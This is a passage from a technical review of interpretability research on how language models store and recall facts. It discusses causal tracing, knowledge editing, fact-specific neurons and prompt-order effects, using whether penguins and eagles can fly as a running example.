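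Hase and colleagues compared each layer's tracing effect with the success of an edit in that layer. The tracing effect gave almost no indication of where an edit would work best. The choice of layer alone, with no information about the fact, predicted success far better. They also tried other kinds of edit, including one designed to resemble causal tracing. In that one, the edited model has to give the right answer even when noise blurs the subject. Tracing predicted success somewhat better there, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

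This means that if restoring a layer recovers a fact, that layer isn't necessarily the one to edit. One explanation is that an edit doesn't have to remove the old fact. If layer 6 adds "can't fly" to the penguin's vector, an edit at layer 15 can add a stronger "can fly", and later attention heads will use the sum. The best layer to edit may then be the one where a new vector most influences later layers, and that layer could be similar for all facts.

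Meng and colleagues' hypothesis partly survives. They conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, which doesn't require each fact to have its own best layer for editing. But the conjecture also weakens the evidence from their edits, because if a fact can be written into any middle layer, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

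### Random places that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025) raised a broader objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied whether a model answers truthfully, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to each selected head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the result with those from 16 sets of randomly chosen heads. The selected heads did much better than the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect.

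However, the method takes the added vectors from the same activations that the probes use to select the heads, so heads on which probes do badly get poor vectors. To compare the locations fairly, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each, training it on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to raise the probability of the truthful one. The trained edit to the selected heads worked about as well as training the corresponding weights for all heads in the model. But edits to random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as training all of them, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

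Producing a behaviour by editing one place in the model does not show that the behaviour is located there. If Wang and Veitch had tested only the selected heads, the evidence that the behaviour was located in them would have looked as strong as it could be.

Their edits were less local than they sound, though. Each edit adds a vector through the chosen head, but multiplies it by a number calculated from the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer:

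added vector = (c·o) × W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads, c weights them, and W_h b_h is the vector added through head h. The strength of an edit to one head could therefore depend on the outputs of the other 31. Truthfulness also affects answers on every subject, so edits in many places may be able to change it, while the fact that penguins can't fly might be more localized. The selected heads kept a small advantage when the model chose between given answers, which could mean that they have a special role in what the model represents but not in what it writes.

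Meng and colleagues can also cite their comparison of layers and positions, which is the kind of control that Wang and Veitch ask for. Edits at the last subject position worked better than edits elsewhere, so success did depend on where the edit was made. But the difference may have a cause other than storage. Later attention heads read the subject's vector at that position, so it is a good place to insert any information about the subject, wherever the model got the original information.

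### Commonsense statements

CounterFact mostly contains facts about named people, places and products, and each fact has one right answer. Properties of animals are more like common sense. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta and colleagues (2023) give the example that an apple can be red or green but not transparent. They tested whether edits to two sizes of GPT-2 can correct the models' judgments about the plausibility of such statements.

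Gupta and colleagues got poor results when they applied an existing editing method directly. The method worked better after they changed how they chose the layers and let the edit act on words other than the subject, such as the verb. The improved version beat the best results from ordinary training by about 11 points on F1, a standard accuracy measure. They conclude that these judgments do depend on localized weights that can be edited. Their evidence is again successful editing, so Wang and Veitch's objection applies to it.

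In the animal question, the effects of an edit depend on the word where it is made. An edit at "penguins" changes the information the model adds about penguins in any sentence, and may also affect similar animals. An edit at "fly" in "Can penguins fly?" changes a vector that already contains information from "penguins", and may affect other questions about flying. If both edits work, neither word is the only place where the model connects penguins with flight.

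### Neurons for one subject, neurons for one question

Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that belong to a whole fact, while later researchers have looked for ones that belong to only one part of a fact.

To find entity cells, the neurons that respond to a single subject, Yona and colleagues compared each neuron's activations on prompts about a subject with its activations on 399 unrelated prompts, and looked for neurons that responded both strongly and consistently:

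score = (average activation)² / standard deviation

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the 200 subjects. Yona and colleagues tested these neurons by multiplying their activations by negative numbers. When they multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while its recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They counted 131 of the 200 neurons as passing. The test doesn't show that the model needs the neuron, because a negative activation makes the neuron add the opposite of its usual vector, which is more disruptive than switching it off.

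They also replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over subjects, and then activated a single cell. For questions the model could answer when it saw the name, its top five predictions included a right answer 63.3% of the time with the subject's own cell and 1.8% of the time with another subject's cell. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best activation strength for each subject.

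Yona and colleagues found one cell for "Paris" in several scripts and another for "Barack Obama" and most of its misspellings. They conclude that the cells represent who or what the subject is, regardless of spelling. But in their full list, Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads activations at the end of the name, so some of these cells may respond mainly to that word. None of the subjects was an animal species, but "king penguin" and "emperor penguin" would be worth testing because they also share a last word.

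The results were much weaker in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells passed the suppression test, but only five of those could restore knowledge about their subject. In OLMo-7B, 37 passed the suppression test and 23 passed the restoration test.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to the attribute a prompt asks about, rather than its subject. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, they ranked the MLP neurons of two Llama 2 models by how well their activations distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts. They then switched off the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on subjects they had not used to find the neurons, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

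Accuracy fell to zero in only one case, so different facts about the same relation depend on these neurons to different degrees. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of 3,000 neurons, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another.

Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. If early neurons identify the penguin and middle-layer neurons detect that the question is about flight, that would fit the route information takes from the subject to the answer. But switching off either kind could remove the answer even if neither stored the fact that penguins can't fly.

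### Individual experts

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP in each layer with several smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. If a patch restores the output of the whole layer, the information could have come from one expert or from several together.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested this on two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight and uses two. They took 256 facts per model and used half to choose a layer and an expert, and half to test that choice. As in ordinary causal tracing, they blurred the subject with noise. They then restored the layer's output at the answer position, or only one expert's contribution to it, and measured how far the logit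 of the right answer rose relative to a wrong one:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's gain minus that of other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. Its contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the one from a different fact gave a gain of −0.032. But restoring it never made the right answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one. The two experts the router selected did better together than random pairs, by 0.303 on average, so the effect came from the pair.

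Mixtral has fewer and larger experts, which might explain the difference, but Lu and colleagues note that the models differ in too many other ways to tell. They also state that their results don't identify where the models store knowledge. They patched only the answer position, by which point the model may already have retrieved the fact. On the eagle prompt, an expert in layer 44 might only help turn a retrieved "can fly" into "yes".

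### Models that fill in blanks

All these models except BERT generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Every position can attend to every other, so the vector at "penguins" can depend on the word "fly" that follows it.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of similar size. In all four, causal tracing pointed to MLP layers in the early to middle part of the model, at the last subject position. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's result is better evidence than Dream's that the location doesn't depend on the order in which a model processes text, because LLaDA was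 trained from scratch, while Dream's training started from the weights of the left-to-right model Qwen2.5.

Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at a time with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. Edits to the diffusion models worked best at the last subject position and much less well after the subject. The best layers to edit overlapped with those that tracing had found but didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them directly, in line with Hase and colleagues' results.

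Longer answers exposed a difference between the two kinds of model. The table gives the share of successful edits by the length of the new answer, with 200 facts for each length:

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 (left to right) | LLaDA (diffusion) | LLaDA with corrected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

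The standard edit searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer when all of the answer's tokens are still blank. The search does not cover the partly filled answers that arise once the model has filled in a token. When Park and Jo took edits that worked with every token blank and revealed the first correct token, the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. Their correction includes partly filled answers in the search and edits the same layers.

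An edit can therefore fail at a suitable location and succeed where the model didn't store the fact. With "Can penguins fly?", a failure would be easy to miss because "yes" is a single token. It might appear only if someone asked how penguins move and the edited model had to write "by flying south".

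## Longer prompts with instructions, several subjects or contradicting text

The eagle template holds six conditions fixed, and a realistic prompt can break any of them:

| Condition | In the template | In a realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | One animal | An eagle and an ostrich in neighbouring enclosures |
| Questions | One attribute | Flight, diet and lifespan in the same message |
| Order | The animal comes before the attribute | The question comes first, then the animal |
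| Instructions | None | A request to answer in one word, or to rely only on the text |
| Competing text | None | A story in which penguins fly |
| Timing | The answer comes immediately | The model writes out some reasoning first |

Researchers have tested most of these conditions, though often with tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. These tasks can show how information reaches the answer position, but not which weights supply a stored fact, such as that eagles can fly.

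### Animal first or question first

The same question can come in two orders:

- Animal first: "Animal: eagle. Question: can it fly? Answer:"
- Question first: "Question: can it fly? Animal: eagle. Answer:"

In the animal-first prompt, as in the original template, the vectors at "eagle" can't depend on the question, so they may represent flight but can't represent that the answer is "yes". In the question-first prompt, attention heads at "eagle" can read "fly", so the model could work out the "yes" at that position, and later heads would only have to copy it to the answer position.

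A transformer applies the same attention heads and MLP layers at every position, so a computation that needs the animal and the question can run at any position with access to both.

A patch between two questions about the same animal could detect the difference. Suppose a researcher copies the vector at "eagle" from a prompt about flying, where the answer is "yes", into a prompt about breathing underwater, where the answer is "no". With the animal first, the recovery score R is 0 at every layer, because the two vectors are identical. With the question first, R could be close to 1 if the model has already worked out the answer at "eagle", or close to 0 if it works it out later, at the answer position. Two researchers studying the same model might therefore reach different conclusions that are both correct, with one using only animal-first prompts and finding that the model produces the answer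 at the end of the prompt, and the other using only question-first prompts and finding that it does so at the animal's name.

The usual patch between an eagle and a penguin could easily miss this. In either order, an early patch at the animal's name should change the answer, because it changes which animal the later layers process.

### A direct test with lists

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, compared the two orders. They gave Llama-70B lists of items and asked it to pick out, for example, the fruit. The prompt supplies the names, but the model has to use stored knowledge to tell which is a fruit, so the task is closer to the animal question than most experiments on longer prompts are.

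When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, selected the matching items. At the last token, each head's query represents the criterion ("is this a fruit?"), while the keys at the items represent what each item is, so the head attends to the items that match. To test this, the researchers took the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. In 86% of such tests, the model's top choice became the item in the second list that met the first prompt's criterion.

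The same heads worked almost as well for picking out people by profession (84%), but less well for picking out landmarks by country (58%) or people by nationality (50%). They were nearly useless for finding words that rhyme (4%). The number of items made little difference, since the score stayed close to 80% with seven wrong items in the list.

When the question came before the list, inserting the queries worked poorly. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model then relies more on another strategy, checking each item while processing it and storing the result as a flag in the item's vector. A low patching score alone would show only that the choice no longer depends on those queries. But if the model applied the question as soon as it could, we would expect a flag at each item.

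For a list of animals, this would mean the model applies the criterion "can fly" at the end of the prompt in one order and at every animal in the other. However, the experiment did not test flight. Its criteria were mostly classes, such as fruit, and a model may process a property with exceptions, such as flight, differently.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar effect of order in models that answer questions about images. Blocking the answer position from attending directly to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came last, but made no difference when it came first. Like other attention knockouts, this leaves indirect routes open, so the model needs the question more than the drop indicates. The answers come from the image, so the result concerns how information from the question reaches the answer position, not how the model recalls facts.

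### What a late passage can't change

The order of a prompt can also determine whether a model uses information at all. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models four-option multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models did much better when the passage came before the question and options than after. With the passage last, they did about as well as with no passage.

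When the passage comes last, the model has already computed the vectors for the options and can't revise them. It can compare the options with the passage only at the answer position, using option vectors that contain nothing about the passage. Ok and Lee tested this explanation with several interventions:

| Order and intervention | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3 |
| Passage first, but options cannot attend to it | 42.5 |
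| Passage last | 54.5 |
| Passage last, with option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5 |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8 |

Copying the option vectors closed about 40% of the gap between the two orders, and repeating the options closed about 56%. Both results support the explanation. The blocking experiment is harder to interpret. It lowered accuracy well below the level for passage-last prompts, so it must have disrupted something besides the information that is unavailable in the reversed order.

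The task is meant to test reading, but one of the four datasets, a set of science questions called SciQ, also seems to test memory. The models scored 87% on it with the passage last and 94% with the passage first. If they mostly ignored a late passage there too, they must have answered many of these questions from stored knowledge. The results would probably be similar for a question about whether eagles can fly, because the model doesn't need a passage to answer it. The position of the passage would matter much more if the question were whether a particular eagle can still fly after an injury that the passage describes.

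### Combining one prompt's request with another's context

Despite these effects of order, models seem to find the answer in partly the same way in very different prompts. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion weights on 15 tasks, which included questions about stories, translation and computer code. Each prompt combined a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the city where the story takes place.

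They took two prompts that differed in both parts and copied the residual stream at the answer position from one to the other. Suppose the vector comes from a prompt that asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the receiving prompt asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. For questions about stories, Pythia-2.8b behaved as follows:

| Layer of the patch | What the model answers | In the example |
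|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | The receiving prompt's request about its own story | Bob |
| Layers 15 and 16 | The copied request about the receiving prompt's story | Paris |
| After layer 27 | The copied request about the original story | Valencia |

The middle row shows that the answer position had received the request by then but had not yet retrieved the answer. Variengien and Winsor found this kind of combination in 98 of the 106 model-task pairs they examined. In those pairs, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gave to correct answers. The main exceptions were large models on a task that only required continuing a repeated pattern.

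Agarwal found the same order for stored facts. The 15 tasks extend this finding to longer prompts, but in 13 of them the answer appears in the prompt. The other two, the factual-recall tasks, require stored facts, but their prompts are short. They also include only people and countries for which GPT-2 could answer every question, so the facts were well known.

In one of those prompts, "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", the word "continent" comes before the name, so the model could work out the answer at the name and discard other facts about him. But Variengien and Winsor could still insert a different request at the answer position and get the matching fact about the original person. If other prompts in the set have the same order, the model either had kept other facts about the person available or could still retrieve them. The patch also worked between stories that start with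 the question and stories that end with it.

These results don't necessarily contradict the flags that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe, because a model could mark the matching items in a list early and still carry the question to the answer position. The tasks also differ, since checking every item is useful when selecting from a list, whereas a question about Muhammad Ali concerns only one person.

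The stability did not extend to individual components. In a closer study of Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found that the components contributing most to the answer changed with superficial details of the prompt. Some attention heads, for example, helped retrieve the city of a story only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco. The study covered only one model and one type of question, but if its result is typical, a map of which layers handle the question and which retrieve the answer would carry over to new prompts better than a list of attention heads. A head that seems essential for the eagle in the short template might contribute little when the same eagle appears in a longer paragraph.

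Variengien and Winsor also inserted competing text into the stories. In one version, they repeated seven times a Russian sentence that set the story in a different city. Pythia-12b's accuracy was only 15.5%, but rose to 97.5% when the researchers copied in the state at the answer position from a prompt without the competing text. The model could still find the right city in the story, so the competing text seems to have mainly changed what the model searched for at the answer position.

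Every request in the study is for a single attribute, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user asks about an eagle's flight, diet and lifespan in the same message.

### Text that contradicts a stored fact

If a story says that penguins can fly, the question "Can penguins fly?" has two defensible answers. The model can read "yes" from the story or recall "no" from training. An experiment with such conflicts involves both reading and recall and can show how they compete.

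Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and Pythia models prompts that contradicted facts about capitals. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others to make nearly 63,000 prompts.

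Larger models relied on memory more than smaller ones, although the largest Pythia model in the study had only 2.8 billion weights. The models also gave the remembered capital more often when the country appeared frequently in the training text, and when the false capital was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing. In an animal version of the test, a story might therefore override what the model has stored about the kakapo but not about the eagle, even if both facts are in the same kind of component.

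Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4b, they found one head in layer 15 that promoted the remembered capital and another in layer 19 that promoted the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the layer 15 head's value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered capital 4%.

As with the entity cells, a negative multiplier is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. Changing this head's output can affect whether the model gives the memorised answer or the one in the prompt, but the head may only be extracting the capital from the country's vector, with the fact stored elsewhere. Yu and colleagues also found it harder to push the model towards the memorised answer than away from it, and they caution that the mechanism may not carry over to other tasks.

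Yes/no questions might be one such case. In the prompt about Poland, an attention head can promote "London" by copying it from the text. But a story about flying penguins might not contain the word "yes", so the model would have to derive its answer from the claim that penguins fly.

### An instruction to trust the text or ignore it

Yu and colleagues didn't specify in their prompts which answer the model should give. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) added an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it, so the same false statement and question had a different correct answer under each instruction. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on this task and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model followed both instructions.

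They then patched the outputs of attention layers at the answer position, between prompts that differed in only one respect:

| Difference between the prompts | Layers whose attention outputs transferred it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 12 to 16, or 13 to 15 in the other direction |
| Remembered answer | 15 to 21, and 24 |
| Answer stated in the text | 15 to 25, and 30 |

The model seems to register the instruction first and load the chosen answer afterwards. These sets of layers are not the only ones that work, because patching only layers after 23 could also transfer the answer from the text. Minder and colleagues patched only the answer position, so their results show when the remembered answer arrives there but don't identify which weights supplied it, at the country's name or elsewhere.

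The researchers next looked for a single direction u at layer 16 that represents the choice between text and memory. To control the choice, they removed the vector's existing value along u and inserted a fixed one:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

They set c to 6 for answering from the text and to −6 for answering from memory. The prompt no longer contained an instruction, so only c told the model which source to use. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model answered correctly both times:

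| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | With a written instruction (%) | With the direction set instead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, then trained on the task | 95 | 83 |
| Instruction-tuned only | 45 | 73 |
| Base model with ten worked examples | 25 | 88 |
| Base model trained on the task | 83 | 20 |

Minder and colleagues found the direction in the model in the first row, and it worked even better in the base model with examples, which suggests it existed before the special training. It failed in the base model they had trained on the task, perhaps because that training had moved that model's weights further from those of the model in the first row.

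The models that followed the written instructions best also had the most clearly separated values along this direction for the two instructions. This doesn't rule out the subspace illusion, because values along an illusory direction can also differ between the two prompts. However, Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely in the residual stream.

In the penguin example, changing one number at layer 16 switched the answer between "yes" and "no" while the weights, story and question stayed the same. The short template has no story, so an experiment on it can only trace how the model answers from memory, not how it would choose between memory and the story. Minder and colleagues also note that models follow the text better when it contains the exact answer than when they have to reason from it.

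### A summary at the end of an instruction

An instruction can also come before the animal it applies to. The flight task by Bigoulaeva and colleagues uses this order and requires a stored fact. Their patches from the end of the instruction raised the rank of the right answer, so the model must have formed a usable summary of the instruction before it read the animal's name.

The best results came from copying vectors from two layers at once. In the version of OLMo-2 with one billion weights, layers 3 and 7 worked well together for the flight task, as did layers 3 and 4, but each layer had much less effect alone. The researchers call this superadditivity:

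effect(i and j together) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

Part of this may come from measuring the effect by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's top prediction, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. If each patch alone moves "yes" from rank 100 to rank 10, each raises the reciprocal rank by 0.09. If both together move it to rank 1, they raise it by 0.99, even if their effects on the logit only add up. The researchers also tested the inequality on the ten pairs of layers with the largest effects for each task, which favours a positive result. But they report the same pattern for logits in the larger model, and the use of reciprocal rank can't explain that.

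One possible reason is that attention heads at later tokens draw information from the instruction at several layers. A vector copied at layer 3 is available to heads in the next few layers, while one copied at layer 7 also contains what the original run had added by then. Copying both would give each group of heads the information it normally receives. Whatever the reason, a researcher who patched one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that the end of the instruction hardly matters.

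The end of the instruction was also not the most important position for flight. The instruction's first sentence asks whether the animal can fly, and its second asks for "yes" or "no". Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced routes through the strongest attention links in the smaller model and found that more routes to the right answer started at the full stop after the first sentence than at the one after the second. The whole question comes before the first full stop, and the second sentence only specifies the form of the answer. Adding such a sentence to the template could therefore make the instruction's last token a misleading place to patch.

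The base model could form these summaries, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning was needed for the summaries to determine which later routes the model used to solve the task. Two versions of a model could therefore represent "can it fly?" at the same position but use that representation differently.

### Subjects that change during the text

A longer text may change what is true of a subject. For example, an eagle can break a wing in the second sentence and recover in the fifth. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied such changes with objects in seven boxes. Their prompts describe what each box contains, add, remove or move objects, and then ask what one box contains. The model has to get the answer from the prompt, because it could not have learned what is in Box 1 from its training text.

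Tang and colleagues used probes to test whether CodeLlama-13B keeps a running record of what all the boxes contain. At the last token, probes correctly identified the box containing each mentioned object less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also did not find up-to-date contents at the phrases that described the changes. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only once the question makes clear which box matters.

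Models may handle general facts about animals differently from details given in the prompt. The athlete study found that a model looks up a person's sport when it reaches the name, even if no question follows. A model could therefore look up "can fly" as soon as it reaches "eagle", but work out which of several eagles is injured only after it reaches the question.

The way the model handled removed objects was fragile. Probes could detect that an object had been taken out of a box at both the object's name and the box's number. When the researchers erased this information at the object's name, the model included the object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box's number had no such effect. *Slot Machines* had found a similar mismatch between what a probe can read and what a model uses. Because the useful tag was attached to the object and not to its box, Tang and colleagues predicted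 that the model would treat the object as gone from every box. They tested three situations and counted how often this happened:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 |

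The larger model made fewer of these errors and almost never failed when the object returned. In the original prompts, each kind of object appeared only once, so a tag that applied everywhere still gave the right answer. A model can therefore score well on a uniform template even if its mechanism is faulty.

An animal version could describe two eagles in separate enclosures and say that a vet has clipped the wings of one. If the model attached "can't fly" to the word "eagle" without linking it to the enclosure, it would wrongly say that neither eagle can fly. With only one eagle in the text, it would answer correctly, and researchers using patching would find the information at the expected position.

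### Answers after written reasoning

The template requires an immediate answer, but models often write out their reasoning first. Every word they write adds a position that later tokens can attend to. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) examines these positions on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model calculates each answer from numbers in the prompt, so the task does not test recall of a stored fact about the subject.

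Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% when it had to answer directly. The researchers saved the vectors from the written reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into the last position of the direct-answer prompt. At least one copied vector led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 99.7%. The successes included problems the model had got wrong when it wrote out its reasoning.

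These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each problem allowed many attempts. If the reasoning has 150 tokens and the researchers patch 16 layers, they make 2,400 patches. Even if each patch had only a 0.2% chance of success, independent of the others, about 99% of problems would have at least one success. The average success rate is more informative, and in Llama it ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer, well above the rate for direct answers. When the researchers replaced the vectors used in successful patches with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% of those patches still worked.

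The vectors carry something useful, but it may not be the solution. In Llama, patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked 34% of the time and those from the last quarter 22%, although the model has usually done less of the calculation by the first quarter. Patches from verbs worked 42% of the time, and patches from the numbers in a calculation only 13%. Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that patches from words such as verbs more often led the model to write out correct reasoning after the patch. Many successful patches may therefore have made the model start reasoning and solve the problem in the new text.

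The same uncertainty would arise if a model wrote "Eagles are large birds with strong wings" before answering "yes". At the answer position, the model could then use "strong wings" from its own text, and patching that phrase might change the answer. The patch would locate the written reason, but the model would have recalled the fact before it wrote "strong".

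## The same fact asked in different ways and of different models

"Can a penguin fly?", "Name a bird that cannot fly" and a story in which a penguin has to cross a crack in the ice can all draw on the fact that penguins cannot fly. A model might not use the same stored information for all three, though. The first prompt names the penguin and asks for a yes or a no. The second doesn't contain the word "penguin", so it has no subject position where the model could look up what it has stored about penguins. The story names the penguin but never asks about flight, so the model has to recall the fact unprompted to write that the bird swam.

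### Measuring overlap

Suppose a researcher searches for the components behind the answer to each of two prompts and finds the sets A and B. Their overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In an invented example, the search finds ten components for "Can a penguin fly?" and ten for "Name a bird that cannot fly", and four components appear in both sets. Together the sets contain 16 different components, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25.

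An overlap of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the model has 1,000 components, two random sets of ten would share 0.1 components on average, for an overlap of about 0.005, so 0.25 is far above chance. But two random sets of 500 would share about 250 components, for an overlap of about 0.33, so 0.25 would be below chance.

If the model has redundant copies of the fact, two searches on the same wording could find different copies. If those two searches overlapped by only 0.30, an overlap of 0.25 between different wordings would be almost as high as it could be.

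A researcher should report the set sizes along with the overlap, because the same overlap can arise in different ways. In the original example, each prompt had six components of its own. If the second prompt had 40 components, including all ten from the first, the overlap would still be 0.25 (10/40), but the first prompt would have no components of its own.

### When a model learns a fact in each format

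Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether different question formats draw on the same stored fact. The facts were countries' capitals and official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, companies' headquarters and musicians' instruments. For each fact, they wrote prompts in six formats, which they call tasks: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. Each task had ten wordings.

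They first looked at when OLMo-3-7B learned each fact, using 105 versions of the model saved during training. If all six tasks read the same stored fact, then a model that can retrieve the fact for one task should also retrieve it for any other task it has mastered:

first success with the fact on task T ≤ the later of (first success with the fact on another task) and (first mastery of task T)

For example, if the model first answers the open question about penguins at checkpoint 20 and masters true/false statements at checkpoint 30, it should judge the statement about penguins correctly by checkpoint 30. In 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and task that Elhelo and colleagues could test, the model did not answer correctly by the expected checkpoint. For a larger model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

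The deadline is strict, however, because a task counted as mastered once the model could retrieve 25% of the facts on it. At that point, the model could still fail to retrieve up to 75% of the facts because it was not yet good at the task, even if it stored each fact only once.

A second test, which avoids this problem, splits the variation in the log-probability of the right answer into a part due to the fact, a part due to the task, and an interaction, which arises when some facts are unusually easy or hard on particular tasks. In the final model, the fact explained 35% of the variation, the interaction 23%, and the task 3%. Most of the rest came from differences between wordings. This is better evidence that facts and tasks are connected, but it doesn't prove separate storage, because an interaction would also appear if one task exaggerated the differences between well-known and obscure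 facts.

Asking whether an animal can fly most resembles judging a statement true or false, the task the model mastered last, near the end of pretraining. Facts the model first learned to produce, by answering an open question or completing a sentence, usually carried over to other tasks better than facts it first learned to recognise among options. Recognising an answer probably requires knowing less about the fact, so correctly answering that a penguin can't fly is weak evidence that the model could name the penguin when asked for a flightless bird.

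### Separate components for each format

Elhelo and colleagues then searched for the components behind each combination of fact and task in four models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights and Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion. They dropped sentence completion, which doesn't suit models trained for chat, and added questions that require two facts. For each combination, they trained a mask that selects MLP neurons and attention heads, using four requirements:

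- Necessity: switching the selected components off should reduce the right answer to chance.
- Sufficiency: when a placeholder such as "xx" replaces the subject, patching in the components' original activations should restore the answer.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect the same fact on other tasks, or other facts on the same task.
- Sparsity: the mask should select as few components as possible.

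They measured the results on wordings not used to train the masks. For countries' official languages in the smaller OLMo model, switching off the selected components lowered accuracy on the intended combination of fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Patching in the activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

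At first, two masks for the same fact could not share components. After this rule was dropped, the average overlap between tasks was still only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004. Two sets of 100 neurons with an overlap of 0.05 would share nine or ten neurons.

The search partly explains the low overlap. A neuron that supported the same fact in every task would violate the specificity requirement, so the search tends to leave it out. A shared store could therefore exist without appearing in any of the masks. Elhelo and colleagues also did not look for a second set of components within the same task, so the overlap between tasks can't be compared with the overlap within one. They acknowledge that their method doesn't show how many sets of weights encode a fact.

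Their best evidence is that they could disrupt one combination of fact and task without disturbing the others. They argue that this rules out a single store of facts that each task uses through its own general machinery. If the model worked that way, damaging a fact in the store should affect it in every task, and damaging one task's machinery should affect every fact in that task.

This leaves a third possibility, a shared store with a separate reader for each combination of fact and task. Elhelo and colleagues reply that such a reader would already encode which fact it serves, so the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion. It would still matter for editing the fact. After one edit to a shared store, the model could answer in every format that penguins fly, while an edit to a reader would change the answer in only one format.

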